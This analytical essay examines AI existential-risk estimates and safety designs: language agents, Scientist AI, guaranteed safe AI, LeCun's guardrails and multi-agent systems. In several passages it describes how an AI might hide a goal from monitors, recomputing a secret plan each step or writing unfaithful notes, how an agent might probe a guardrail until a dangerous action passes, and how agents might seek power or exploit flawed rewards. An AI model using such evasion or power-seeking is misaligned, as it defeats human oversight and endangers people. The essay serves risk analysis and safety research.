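Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini judge that language agents reduce the probability of premises 3 and 5 "very substantially" and of premise 4 "moderately". They leave the probability of premise 6 unchanged. They put numbers on these words in two ways. On a strong reading, "very substantially" means a tenfold reduction and "moderately" means a halving. On a modest reading, the reductions are 50% and 25%.

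| Carlsmith's premise | Carlsmith | Strong reading | Modest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that perform similarly | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| 4. Some systems seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| 5. This grows into the permanent disempowerment of humanity | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Product | 9.9% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

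The strong reading lowers the risk by a factor of 200 (10 × 2 × 10), and the modest reading lowers it by a factor of about 5.3 (2 × 1.33 × 2). The paper's overall conclusion, a reduction of one order of magnitude, matches neither. A tenfold reduction in premise 3 alone would produce it, even if readable plans contributed nothing. So would a 25% reduction in premise 4 together with reductions of about 63% each in premises 3 and 5. The paper's figure isn't an average of the two readings either, because their geometric mean is about 33.

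Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer the two calculations as illustrations and say that they find precise probabilities difficult to assign. No measurement supports any of the reductions. "Very substantially" could reasonably mean 50% or 90%, and choosing one rather than the other changes the answer by a factor of 25. The calculations are useful for showing which premises would have to change, but they provide no independent evidence that those premises do change, or by how much.

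Their wording of premise 4 also differs from Carlsmith's. His version requires power-seeking that causes more than $1 trillion of damage, but theirs requires only that some systems meet inputs that cause them to seek power. This weaker event should be more likely than 65%, and less likely to grow into a catastrophe. The resulting errors in the two estimates may roughly cancel when the probabilities are multiplied. But the change in wording makes it harder to say what a readable plan achieves, because catching a system before it does serious damage would count against premise 4 in Carlsmith's version and premise 5 in theirs.

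A larger problem is that the same few reasons support several reductions. The ease of giving goals in words lowers the probability of both premise 3 and premise 4. Readable plans help make language agents easier to align, which bears on premise 3, and they are the only reason for the reduction in premise 5. A reason can support more than one reduction only if it still holds after the earlier premises have come true. The estimate for premise 5 assumes that AI systems have already sought power although people told them in plain language what to do. If so, the sentences in the files probably did not control the system, and a monitor that reads them is less likely to catch it.

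### Adoption inside the same numbers

The revised probabilities combine judgements about how safe language agents are and how likely people are to use them. The 0.05% is therefore an estimate of the total misalignment risk once AGI exists, not of the risk if people build only language agents.

The claimed reductions in risk depend on how widely language agents are adopted. If language agents carried no risk and every other design carried Carlsmith's 9.9%, language agents would need a 99.5% share of adoption to bring the total down to 0.05%. A tenfold reduction would require a 90% share, and the modest reading about 81%. If language agents carry any risk themselves, the required shares are higher.

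Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give four reasons to expect wide adoption. Language agents plan better than rival systems, and they are easier to use because people can talk to them. Governments, companies and consumers prefer systems that can explain themselves. The safety advantages should also attract investment. These are good reasons to expect a large share, but they don't seem strong enough to justify 99.5%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves expect that language agents may struggle with tasks that take practice or experiment, which would give developers a reason to put more money into reinforcement learning. They suggest adding reinforcement-learning modules for narrow skills. A formula would again set the goal within those modules, so the argument from plain language would not apply there.

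In an online reply to a reader who asked what would happen if language agents worked as hoped, they said one possible outcome was systematic conflict between humans and language agents on one side and the successors of systems such as Gato on the other. That might turn out well for humanity, but in that future other designs are common and powerful enough to fight humans and language agents.

The paper's prediction that language agents will be widely adopted is also in tension with its recommendation that researchers put resources into them as an especially effective way to reduce risk. If language agents would become dominant anyway because they are more capable and easier to use, encouragement would add little. Encouragement matters most if their share would otherwise be low, in which case the 0.05% figure is far too optimistic. A forecaster who reads the paper in 2026, and whose p(doom)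 already accounts for the spread of text-based agents, has no reason to divide that estimate by ten on learning that such agents exist.

### Could the model have goals of its own?

A language agent could have a harmless goal in its files while its language model has a different one. Asked to organise a Valentine's Day party, the model might write a party plan that secretly serves another purpose. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider this case with an imaginary future model, GPT-10, and conclude that the architecture would make such deception very difficult. They argue that the model is not told that its answers drive an agent or how the program uses them, so it has no incentive to mislead anyone and no way to predict how an answer would affect the agent's actions. Its internal numbers do not change while the agent is running, so a plan that lasted longer than one answer would have to go into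 the memory file, where people could read it.

The two philosophers also posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter thought that ordinary training had already weakened this defence. Companies adjust their models by rating how they behave over fairly long tasks, and the commenter thought this in effect teaches a model that it will be used as the basis of an agent. Kirk-Giannini replied that whether a model is an agent and whether it knows that an agent is using its answers are separate questions. He asked readers to imagine being GPT-4, answering hundreds of thousands of people and forgetting each exchange immediately. Now and then a prompt asks what a person with certain beliefs and desires would do. To exploit this, the model would have to work out that the prompt came from an agent that can act in the world, form a plan to manipulate that agent, and store the plan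 where it could find it later but outside observers could not.

The commenter expected developers to remove much of this difficulty by training special versions of their models to work as agents, describing the situation in the prompt, and supplying an external memory. Kirk-Giannini answered that a model trained to act as an agent and then left to operate in the world is quite different from a language agent in the paper's sense. He wrote that the existence of unsafe designs does not refute the claim that some ways of setting up a language agent are safer.

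This answer defends the comparison between designs but not the tenfold estimate. If the safety argument applies only to agents like those in Smallville, the calculation has to use the adoption share of such agents, not of everything that plans in text. The commenter made much the same point, adding that people would probably find the other kind of agent more useful or more profitable.

Another critic doubted that a model would need to store a secret plan at all. The same model, given a similar prompt, tends to reach the same conclusion, so it could work out the plan afresh at each step and write down only the innocent parts. It could also easily infer its situation. If a prompt lists several failed attempts at a problem, and they are the ones the model would have made itself, a program is probably calling it in a loop.

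The written reasoning may also be misleading even if the agent has no secret goal. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that when a prompt hinted at a particular answer, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes argued for that answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a language agent's prompts would not contain such hints, and that GPT-4 did not make the mistake when they tried similar prompts. But an agent's prompts contain whatever it has observed, which can include other people's opinions, so hints would be hard to keep out. The GPT-4 check is more relevant, but they give no figures for it.

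They also suggest having a trusted older model, such as GPT-4, grade each plan for danger, with the program refusing to act on any plan that fails. The program could also require ten copies of the model to recommend the same plan. This would guard against occasional errors but do little against a goal that the model acquired in training, because all ten copies would have it. The grader is a better safeguard, provided that a dangerous plan looks dangerous when written down.

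Perhaps the most cautious suggestion is to keep GPT-4 as the part that reasons and improve everything around it, giving the agent a longer memory, faster reasoning and better tools. A model that people already understood fairly well would then do the planning. Developers improved the tools and memory, but they also kept replacing the model with more capable ones.

### How agents have changed since 2023

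The paper was right that agents that plan in text would spread. Perrier (2025) describes language model agents that appear to reason and plan in natural language and are already used in finance. Research on the more structured kind of agent also continues. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes how to build agents from templates that each specify a set of functions and how they interact. Smallville's sequence of observing, reflecting and planning is one such design.

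The assumption that the model lacks information about its role fits Smallville much better than it fits the usual language agent. In Smallville, the program sends the model narrow questions and assembles the answers. In the usual design, the prompt gives the model the goal and the earlier steps, and the model itself chooses the next step. It cannot choose between searching the web and running code unless the prompt describes both, so the prompt contains most of what Kirk-Giannini thought the model would have to deduce. Developers have no reason to withhold this information, because the agent would work badly without it.

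Training has also changed, because developers now run reinforcement learning inside the agent software. The model's internal numbers still stay fixed while an agent is at work, as the paper assumed, but they already reflect many earlier attempts at similar tasks, including which kinds of answer led to which results. Even when a user gives the goal in plain English, a scoring formula has already shaped how the model pursues it. This brings back the problem of the flipped Lego brick. In the experiment that Financial Express reported, the model that broke out of a simulated enclosure had learned from flawed scoring. One experiment cannot show how often this happens, but it shows that bad habits learned from a faulty score can carry over to other tasks.

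It is less clear whether agents can hide their plans. Most of what they do still passes through text that people can read, which is an advantage over a system like Gato. But training that rewards results does not push the model to keep its notes complete or easy to follow, and a shorthand that people cannot read might work just as well. Only tests of monitorability on actual models can settle how incomplete or hard to read their notes have become.

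These changes greatly affect the estimate. Suppose that every advanced system is a language agent in the loose sense, but only a fifth of them work like Smallville. If the strong reading is right for that fifth and the rest are as risky as Carlsmith thought, the total risk is 0.2 × 0.05% + 0.8 × 9.9%, or 7.9%. If readable text alone halves the risk of the rest, the total is 4.0%. The total then depends almost entirely on how safe an agent is when it has readable text but lacks the other features of the 2023 design, and the paper gives no estimate for such an agent.

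### Allowing for the chance that the argument fails

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do not adjust for argument error, the chance that their reasoning is itself wrong. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it fails because the sentences in the files turn out not to control what a very capable agent does, and that the risk in that case is Carlsmith's 9.9%. On the strong reading the risk becomes

0.7 × 0.05% + 0.3 × 9.9% = 3.0%

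and on the modest reading it becomes 4.3%. A 200-fold reduction has shrunk to 3.3-fold, and a 5.3-fold reduction to 2.3-fold. Nearly all of the 3.0% comes from the possibility of failure. Anyone who wants to keep a tenfold reduction on the strong reading must be more than 90% sure that the argument is sound. On the modest reading even certainty is not enough.

The same assumptions show why, even on the strong reading, one cannot simply divide the probability of premise 5 by ten. If premise 3 comes true and safe systems prove hard to build, that is evidence against the argument, because this outcome has a probability of 40% if the argument fails and only 4% if it is sound. The chance that the argument is sound then drops from 70% to 19%, and to 10% if systems go on to seek power.

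| Premise | Strong reading | With a 30% chance of failure | Chance that the argument is sound if the premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% | 15% | 19% |
| 4 | 32.5% | 59% | 10% |
| 5 | 4% | 36% | 1% |
| 6 | 95% | 95% | 1% |
| Product | 0.05% | 3.0% | |

If the earlier premises are true, the probability of premise 5 should be 36%, hardly lower than Carlsmith's 40%. Reading an agent's plans would prevent few of the remaining catastrophes, because most of them happen when the plans are a poor guide to what the agent does. Readable plans would help more if they sometimes exposed a system whose written goals had failed to control it. For instance, a system might ignore an instruction not to seek power but still write down how it intends to gain power.

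The 30% is only an example, and changes since 2023 suggest a higher figure, because developers now tell models that they are acting as agents and train them for the role. The paper relied on developers doing neither. At 50%, the strong reading gives a risk of 5.0%, half of Carlsmith's estimate. Evidence about agents that disobey their instructions would narrow these figures most, especially evidence of how often the agents' own notes reveal the disobedience.

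## Scientist AI, guaranteed safe AI and built-in guardrails: does the safety follow from the design?

The case for language agents depends on the assumption that the sentences in an agent's files control what the agent does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini gave reasons to expect this but little direct evidence. Other designs rely on other assumptions. To find them, a reader can ask what property supporters claim for the design, which parts produce it, what has to be true for those parts to work, and what observation would show that the property is missing.

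The last question is meant to catch designs that are safe only by definition. If "Scientist AI" just means an AI without goals, then no Scientist AI can seek power, but a developer learns nothing from this about her own system. The claim that a particular training method produces a system without goals is more informative, because she could disprove it by training a system that way and finding a goal in it.

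The claim about language agents, for example, would be false if they regularly acted against their written goals without any sign of it in their notes.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, thinks the main danger comes from agency, the pursuit of goals through action. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose an AI that explains and predicts the world without trying to change it. They claim that its answers depend on the evidence and never on the effects those answers would have.

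The general idea dates back to at least 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, contrasted agents with "tool AI", which works like a map application that shows a route but does not drive the car. Other researchers studied "oracles", superintelligent systems that would answer questions from inside a sealed environment. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, note that this earlier work tried to contain a fully formed superintelligence. They want to train a system that never acquires preferences, so that its safety does not depend on how well it is contained.

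A Scientist AI has two main components. The world model produces theories that could explain the data, and the inference machine uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. The method is Bayesian, which means each theory starts with some weight and gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted the observations. The system then averages over the theories instead of choosing one.

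Averaging over theories by weight makes a large difference when a mistake could cause serious harm. Suppose the evidence leaves two theories about a new drug. One has a weight of 90% and implies a 0.1% chance of serious harm, and the other has a weight of 10% and implies a 50% chance. A system that adopted only the likelier theory would estimate the risk at 0.1%, whereas the weighted average is about 5.1%.

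No computer can average over every possible theory, so a neural network would have to approximate the result. Bengio and his co-authors point out that their training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data, and more computing power should bring the network closer to that solution. They therefore expect a Scientist AI to become safer as it grows, whereas some experiments suggest that current systems become more deceptive as they grow. But their argument concerns the limit of unlimited computing power, and it doesn't establish how close a network of any particular size would come.

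The 2025 paper proposes three uses for the system: helping human scientists, checking the actions of AI agents, and helping researchers work out how to build more powerful AI safely. As a check on agents, or guardrail, the system would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause various harms, and a program would block the action if the probability was too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. It also recommends backing up the predictor with other controls at least partly independent of it, in case the argument for the predictor is wrong.

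### What LawZero has proved and built

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop these ideas, with $30 million in funding, according to Fortune. Its 2026 paper describes the design in much more detail and includes an attempted proof that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

An ordinary language model learns to write what a person might write, including lies and pleas for survival. LawZero would instead label most of the training text as a record of who said what. If the Flat Earth Society states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the data record that the Society said so, and the system treats the claim itself as a hypothesis, which would get a negligible probability because it fits badly with everything else. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements enter the data as facts. Users can then ask whether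 a claim is true, rather than what people would say about it.

A second component, the Explainer, generates statements relevant to a question, as a person might sketch a proof before judging whether a theorem is true. The predictor estimates the probability of each statement and combines the results. The system can show these statements with its answer so that people can check the reasoning.

The most important requirement is that the predictor learns from a fixed set of data and that nothing in its training favours a version of it because of what its predictions caused. Bengio and colleagues call this *consequence-invariant* training. It rules out the usual kind of reinforcement learning, as well as subtler feedback such as saving several versions of the predictor, releasing them, and keeping the one whose forecasts worked out best. The predictor may still answer questions about the consequences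 of an action, including publishing its own forecast.

Every answer then has to pass a guardrail, which blocks it if answering would raise the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the odds) too much compared with not answering. For rare harms, this limits the relative increase in risk. Doubling a risk from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by 0.70, and doubling it from one in a million to two in a million raises them by 0.69, so a limit of 0.5 would block an answer that did either.

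Small increases can still add up. If each of 100 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.05, and the increases add, the odds rise 148-fold, which would take a probability of 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5%. LawZero's argument therefore needs a separate assumption that the total risk from the guarded answers stays within a limit, even when the predictor is perfectly honest.

The main theorem concerns predictors that would be dangerous even behind the guardrail, because they underestimate harm. It compares networks that score about equally well on the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous networks in any such group before training, when the networks are random. Let C be the most that training can multiply that share. Then, at every stage of training,

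probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If C is 100 million, the limit rises to 10%. The proof takes only a few lines if C is assumed to be finite, so the theorem's value depends on how large C and R are. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either number in practice.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In one example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, which can happen only if the predictor that is supposed to stop it misjudges 100 critical messages for each user. If each of these 10,000 mistakes is made by 1% of networks, and the mistakes are independent, the share of networks that makes all of them is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this calculation only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem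 does not assume independence.

The assumption matters a great deal because the same network produces all the answers, and its mistakes tend to occur together. Suppose 1% of the networks in a group generally underestimate the harm of gradual influence. Those networks might make all 10,000 mistakes, and R would then be about 1%. Training should correct such a broad fault if it includes enough questions about this kind of harm, as the design requires. But R depends on how common such faults are, and we can learn little about that by multiplying the probabilities of separate errors.

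LawZero is still some way from a working system of this kind. The 2026 paper sets requirements for labelling the data but gives no finished algorithm, and it leaves experimental tests to future work. Two weeks after the paper's date, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA and called them essential for training and evaluating the core components at scale. This suggests that most of the large-scale training had yet to happen.

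Early experiments may also be hard to interpret. LawZero does not intend to start from an existing language model, because such a model has already learned to imitate people. But it suggests that researchers could gather evidence by retraining one with the new method. If the retrained model behaved badly, supporters could blame the original model, so a clear test needs a predictor trained from scratch on labelled data.

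### Bengio's change of view

In January 2026, six months before the paper, Bengio said his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year (Goldman 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). Three years earlier he had felt "desperate" because he had no idea how to solve the problem. He said he was now very confident that people could build AI systems without hidden goals, and he thought it might happen soon enough to matter. He acknowledged that few others who work on catastrophic risk share this view.

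He gave no number for the change in the interview, so "a big margin" could mean a fall in his p(doom) from 50% to 25% or from 20% to 5%. Fortune has also quoted him as saying that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, but that is a view about how much risk people should tolerate, not an estimate of the risk.

Bengio's confidence is mainly about whether a safe design is possible. The risk to the world also depends on whether developers would accept a system without agency. According to Goldman, Bengio called the pressure to automate work "irresistible" at the 2025 World Economic Forum in Davos. In the 2026 interview, he also worried that people might misuse a safe method for political ends.

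A forecaster could reasonably have treated Bengio's optimism in January as evidence that he had seen good arguments. LawZero has since published many of them. Someone who finds the paper convincing and lowers her risk estimate should not lower it again because Bengio is optimistic, since the same arguments produced his optimism.

### Does a predictor stay a predictor?

Bengio and colleagues conceded in 2025 that people could turn a Scientist AI into an agent. A user could ask it what to do next to reach some goal, follow the answer, report what happened and ask again. A short program containing the goal could run the same loop without a user, relying on the predictor for the intelligence.

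LawZero would put any goals in the surrounding program, where people can read them, and have the guardrail check each action. This is a weaker property than having no goals. The design resembles a language agent, whose goals are also in readable files, except that the model itself would have no aims of its own if its training had worked. But even a harmless goal can lead to a harmful plan, and an honest answer to "What is most likely to achieve this?" may well involve gaining power. The guardrail would have to recognise such a plan as harmful, and the designers' definition of harm would have to cover it. The 2026 theorem does not cover the safety of agents built this way.

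Using the predictor to check someone else's agent is even harder, because the agent chooses which actions to propose. Suppose the guardrail misses one dangerous action in a thousand. If an agent proposes 1,000 dangerous actions without regard to the guardrail, about one should get through. An agent that can revise its plan until the guardrail accepts it may find the gaps much more often. LawZero's theorem does not cover hostile queries, which are what an agent with bad aims would send. The labelling of data might give some protection, because the system would treat a document telling it to ignore its instructions only as a record that someone wrote those words. But labelling would not stop an agent from finding a dangerous action that the predictor mistakenly rates as safe.

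Goals might also arise inside the predictor during training. To predict people well, a network has to work out what someone with particular aims would do, so it needs some of the computations used in planning, even if it never makes plans of its own. LawZero replies that its training does not reward using these computations to influence the world. The agents that kept collecting useless keys and shields had learned from rewards for what happened in their simulated worlds. A predictor that distorted its forecasts to steer events would lose accuracy without being rewarded for the outcome. This is a good reason to expect fewer unwanted goals, but some could remain, because a goal that rarely affected the forecasts might reduce accuracy too little for training to remove it.

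The claim that dangerous predictors are rare among random networks has to cover these remaining cases. Rarity alone would prove little, because random networks that can translate French are also very rare, yet training easily produces them. The theorem avoids this problem by comparing only networks with similar scores. But random networks almost never score well, so researchers cannot generate many good ones at random and count how many are dangerous. They would need indirect methods, and the paper suggests some from statistical physics.

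The Explainer offers some protection against hidden goals because the predictor must support its answers with statements that fit together. Bengio and colleagues admit that a network could still hold beliefs it never states, and could in principle give coherent explanations while distorting only the answers that matter for safety. They argue that this would require the same rare coordination as other dangerous patterns, so the defence again depends on the sizes of C and R.

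They do propose two ways to test this. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors among networks with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. Researchers could also check whether signals that guide training, such as the direction in which the network's numbers are changing, help to identify dangerous networks. If so, training might favour such networks by accident, and C could be large.

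Another difficulty is that a forecast can change the event it predicts. Suppose depositors trust an AI system that estimates the probability that a bank will fail. A forecast of 2% might be accurate because it keeps them calm, and a forecast of 90% might also be accurate because it makes them rush to withdraw their money. Whether the bank survives could therefore depend on which accurate forecast the system gives.

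In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking what would happen if the Scientist AI did not exist or had no influence. This gives a single answer, but it may be wrong about the real bank if depositors read it. Under the 2026 design, the predictor estimates what would follow from publishing each possible figure. If more than one would prove accurate, the surrounding program chooses between them by a written rule. If the rule is to prefer the figure that leads to less harm, the program would publish 2%. The forecast still affects what happens to the bank, but people wrote the rule for choosing it, and others can inspect that rule.

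LawZero also gives a mathematical example of how consequence-invariance limits steering. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast affects the odds. If nothing in the prior or the data distinguishes the two directions, a consequence-invariant predictor must treat them alike, so it cannot push the number towards +5 from both sides. The predictor could still push the number towards zero, because swapping the directions leaves zero in place. The strength of this protection in the real world depends on how many such symmetries exist, which the paper leaves open.

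In a risk estimate, the chance that an assumption fails matters more than the limit in the theorem. If that chance is 30%, and the risk of catastrophe when the assumption fails is 10%, the estimate is about 3% whether the limit is one in a million or one in a billion. Experiments that tested the assumptions would therefore help far more than proving a lower limit.

### Guaranteed safe AI

LawZero tries to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) allows any method of producing an AI system, as long as someone can prove that the system meets a safety requirement. Bengio also co-authored this paper, so the two proposals do not come from independent groups.

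Dalrymple and his co-authors argue that testing cannot provide enough confidence in the safety of dangerous systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. They compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of engineering later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

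A guarantee needs three parts. The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, the *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and the *verifier* provides a proof that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. One of the paper's examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The specification could be a list of forbidden sequences, and the world model would describe how the machine turns an order into a molecule. The proof would have to show that no order produces anything on the list.

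It would be much harder to prove that the machine never makes anything harmful to people, because the specification would need a precise definition of harm and the world model would need to cover human biology. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

The verifier may be the easiest part to trust. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a few hundred lines of code can check one mechanically. An untrusted AI could therefore search for the proof while people relied only on the checker. *AI and World Models* (2026) suggests that a conventional program might similarly check Scientist AI's inferences. It adds that any proof of safety depends on a model of the world, so the two proposals face many of the same difficulties.

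A proof of this kind limits the probability that the system violates the specification *if the world model is right*. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for allowing for errors. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system that provably meets the specification will meet it for n steps in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Even if the proof is flawless, an error rate of one in 10,000 per step guarantees at least a 99% chance of no errors over 100 steps, but only a 37% chance over 10,000. The error rate also has to hold in whatever situations the AI brings about, and the paper warns that powerful AI will probably create new ones.

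"Guaranteed" can mean very different things. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models, specifications and verifiers by the safety they would provide. Among world models, a neural network simulator that was learned from data and that nobody can interpret ranks near the bottom. A model that experts have fully checked ranks higher, and one that provably agrees with the laws of physics ranks higher still. Even a strong proof gives a weak guarantee if the world model is weak or the specification leaves out an important harm.

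Andrew Dickson made the best-known criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and hold in the physical world only as far as the symbols describe it accurately. For many of the threats that worry people most, such as new diseases or the manipulation of people, nobody has such a description or could collect enough data to make one. He doubts that advances in AI will change this soon. Even a good proof about a machine would apply to a particular copy only if someone had inspected that copy and made sure nobody had altered it.

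Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They say that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model yields a weak guarantee rather than a false one. The model also need not predict exactly what people will do, because the verifier can check that the system is safe for every behaviour in a broad range. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

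The boldest defence of guaranteed safe AI is that an AI system can carry out complicated, dangerous plans only if the world is predictable enough to model, so if the AI can predict the results of its actions, an accurate model must be possible. But this doesn't show that the model would be good enough to prove the system safe. An attacker needs to find only one plan that works, and can adjust it when something goes wrong, while the verifier has to cover every plan the system might choose.

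Dickson's criticism most weakens the hope of proving that a general-purpose AI will not harm people. It matters much less for software, where engineers already know the rules of the programming language and can often state exactly what a program should do. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that translates code from C to Rust and proves that the new program does the same as the old one. Such proofs could reduce some dangers by making it harder for an AI to break into computers, but they would not show that the AI itself is safe.

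The main public effort in this area, the Safeguarded AI programme, has moved in that direction. It is run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, and was first led by David Dalrymple. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme set out in 2024 to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in fields where safety is critical. ARIA planned to award £18 million to a nonprofit to develop the machine learning, and invited other teams to use the resulting "gatekeeper AI" for tasks such as managing energy networks and clinical trials.

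ARIA later moved away from the machine-learning work it had originally planned, expanded its work on mathematical tools, and shifted the main focus of the applications towards cybersecurity. It describes these changes as a response to rapid progress in frontier AI. Dalrymple has become a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann now directs the programme. The new direction makes the programme a weaker test of the original idea, though it does not refute it. If the new work succeeds, it will show that AI can help to prove properties of software, where accurate models are easiest to get. It will provide much less evidence about whether a gatekeeper could control a powerful AI in the physical world.

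### LeCun's built-in guardrails

Yann LeCun wants to build guardrails into the way an AI chooses its actions. He set out the architecture in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) and calls the approach objective-driven AI. One module estimates the current state of the world. An actor module proposes a series of actions, a world model predicts their results, and a cost module scores those results. Before the system acts, the actor adjusts the proposed actions to minimize the predicted cost.

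Engineers would write the guardrails by hand in one part of the cost module, which training could not change. Another part, the critic, would learn to estimate costs further in the future. The claim is that the system cannot choose a plan without taking the guardrails into account. Current language models, by contrast, learn from examples to refuse dangerous requests, and users can sometimes get around these refusals with a cleverly worded prompt.

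Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects future AI to differ greatly from today's language models, objected in 2023 that LeCun had left the hardest problem unsolved. LeCun's architecture has a place for objectives, but nobody knows how to write the right ones. For example, an engineer can write code that limits the force of a household robot's arm, because a sensor can measure force. But no sensor measures whether the robot has deceived its owner, or whether she would approve of a plan if she understood it.

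Even a measurable guardrail may not work as intended. Suppose a designer sets a penalty of 1,000 units for a household robot that injures someone, and a faster way of doing the housework gains the robot 2 units but adds a 0.1% chance of injury. The expected penalty is 1 unit, so the robot chooses the faster way. Raising the penalty only reduces the risk the robot will accept for the same gain. If the designer instead forbids any chance of injury, the robot can do nothing, because every movement carries some risk.

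The learned parts are another weakness. Even if the guardrails are intact, the critic may misjudge future costs in situations absent from training. The world model may also fail to predict some harms. Plans that cause those harms get too low a predicted cost, and the actor tends to find them because it searches for plans with a low predicted cost. Scientist AI would face the same problem when checking a hostile agent, but in LeCun's design the search happens inside the system even if nobody is hostile.

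LeCun expects engineers to solve such problems gradually, and has compared the task to making jet engines reliable. This is plausible for robots that drop plates or bump into furniture, since designers can see what went wrong and change the objectives. It is much less reassuring for a system that could cause irreversible harm the first time a guardrail fails. Byrnes's objection shows that the architecture alone gives little reason to lower an estimate of risk. Every design needs some way of deciding what counts as harm, so the objection does not show that this architecture is more dangerous than others.

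The table applies the four questions to all three proposals, with the parts that produce each property listed beside it.

| Proposal | Claimed property and the parts that produce it | Key assumption | Evidence so far | Refuting test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Answers do not serve hidden goals: labelled data, training without feedback from consequences, a guardrail | Dangerous predictors are rare, and training does not favour them | A theorem whose two main quantities nobody can compute; no published test of the complete design | Train predictors from the beginning on labelled data and find many that underestimate harm in a coordinated way |
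| Guaranteed safe AI | The chance of violating a specification has a proven limit: world model, specification, verifier | The model covers every relevant effect, and the specification covers every serious harm | Proofs for software and some engineered systems; none for a general-purpose AI acting in the world | Find a verified system that causes the forbidden harm more often than the proof allows |
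| Objective-driven AI | Every plan takes the guardrails into account: fixed costs, critic, world model, actor | Engineers can write the right objectives, and the system predicts violations correctly | Designers can write limits on measurable quantities such as force; no agreed way to write broader objectives | Find plans with a low predicted cost that cause serious harm when the system carries them out |

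## Systems made of many agents: does dividing the work lower the risk?

Scientist AI and guaranteed safe AI each depend on one component that checks what another proposes. Some researchers would go further and divide the work among many limited agents, so that no single system has enough ability, information or authority to take over. This can reduce the risk only if the agents do not all fail at once or pool their abilities for a purpose their owners never approved.

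### Three proposals

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, set out one version, called comprehensive AI services, in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. Each service is a system that does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. Together, the services could do whatever people wanted from a superintelligence, including developing new services, so AI research could speed up without any one system rewriting itself. Drexler accepts that someone could still build a unified agent with goals of its own, but he argues that developers would have little need for one and that a world already equipped with powerful services could contain it. He also expects that people could have advanced systems check each other, because it would be hard to coordinate a deception among systems with different designs,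 different information and no shared history.

Carlsmith's estimate already allows for some chance that specialised systems will do the work in place of systems that plan and might seek power.

In *Safe and Profitable SuperIntelligence*, a white paper for the company iQ, Kaplan (2024) warns that AI could cause human extinction and proposes a network of people and AI agents as the solution. The individual agents could be black boxes, like today's language models, but they would work together through shared, explicit rules and records that people could audit. Millions of human members would teach the agents and vote on how the system should behave. Kaplan compares this to a society, which regulates what people do without inspecting their brains. He concedes that the system's values might change as it develops, but claims that it would stay safe even when people could no longer keep pace with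 it. It is hard to see what the votes would achieve by then. Kaplan also presents the network as the fastest route to superintelligence, and reaching it sooner could cancel some of the benefit of a safer design.

Ben Goertzel's June 2026 proposal is mainly about who owns and runs the system. Hyperon, the system he has spent years developing, combines neural networks with logical reasoning and programs that evolve by trial and selection. It would run on many ordinary computers with no central owner, coordinated through a blockchain, a public ledger shared by many computers. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel argues that the safety of open or closed development depends on seven conditions, which he calls hinges.

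| Condition | What it asks | Goertzel's answer for Hyperon |
|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Does the first AGI need giant computing centres that governments can watch? | No, ordinary scattered hardware is enough |
| Observability | Can people tell what the system is doing? | Yes, they can read its inferences and programs |
| Takeoff | Does self-improvement come gradually or in a sudden leap? | Nobody knows, but people could follow each step |
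| Forkability | Can someone run a private copy for their own purposes? | A copy would lose the network's shared knowledge and its other agents |
| Lead-scaling | Does the whole network stay ahead of a breakaway group? | Yes, because more participants make it improve faster |
| Offence and defence | Does an early advantage help attackers or defenders more? | Many independent observers help defenders, but no design makes engineered diseases easy to stop |
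| Stewardship | Are those in charge well-meaning and competent? | Participants would govern together under constitutional limits |

Goertzel names three weaknesses. A small group with a much weaker copy might still be able to make a biological weapon. A determined state could reproduce enough of the network's advantages outside it. Rich participants could also take control of the network's governance, a problem he says his colleagues have not solved.

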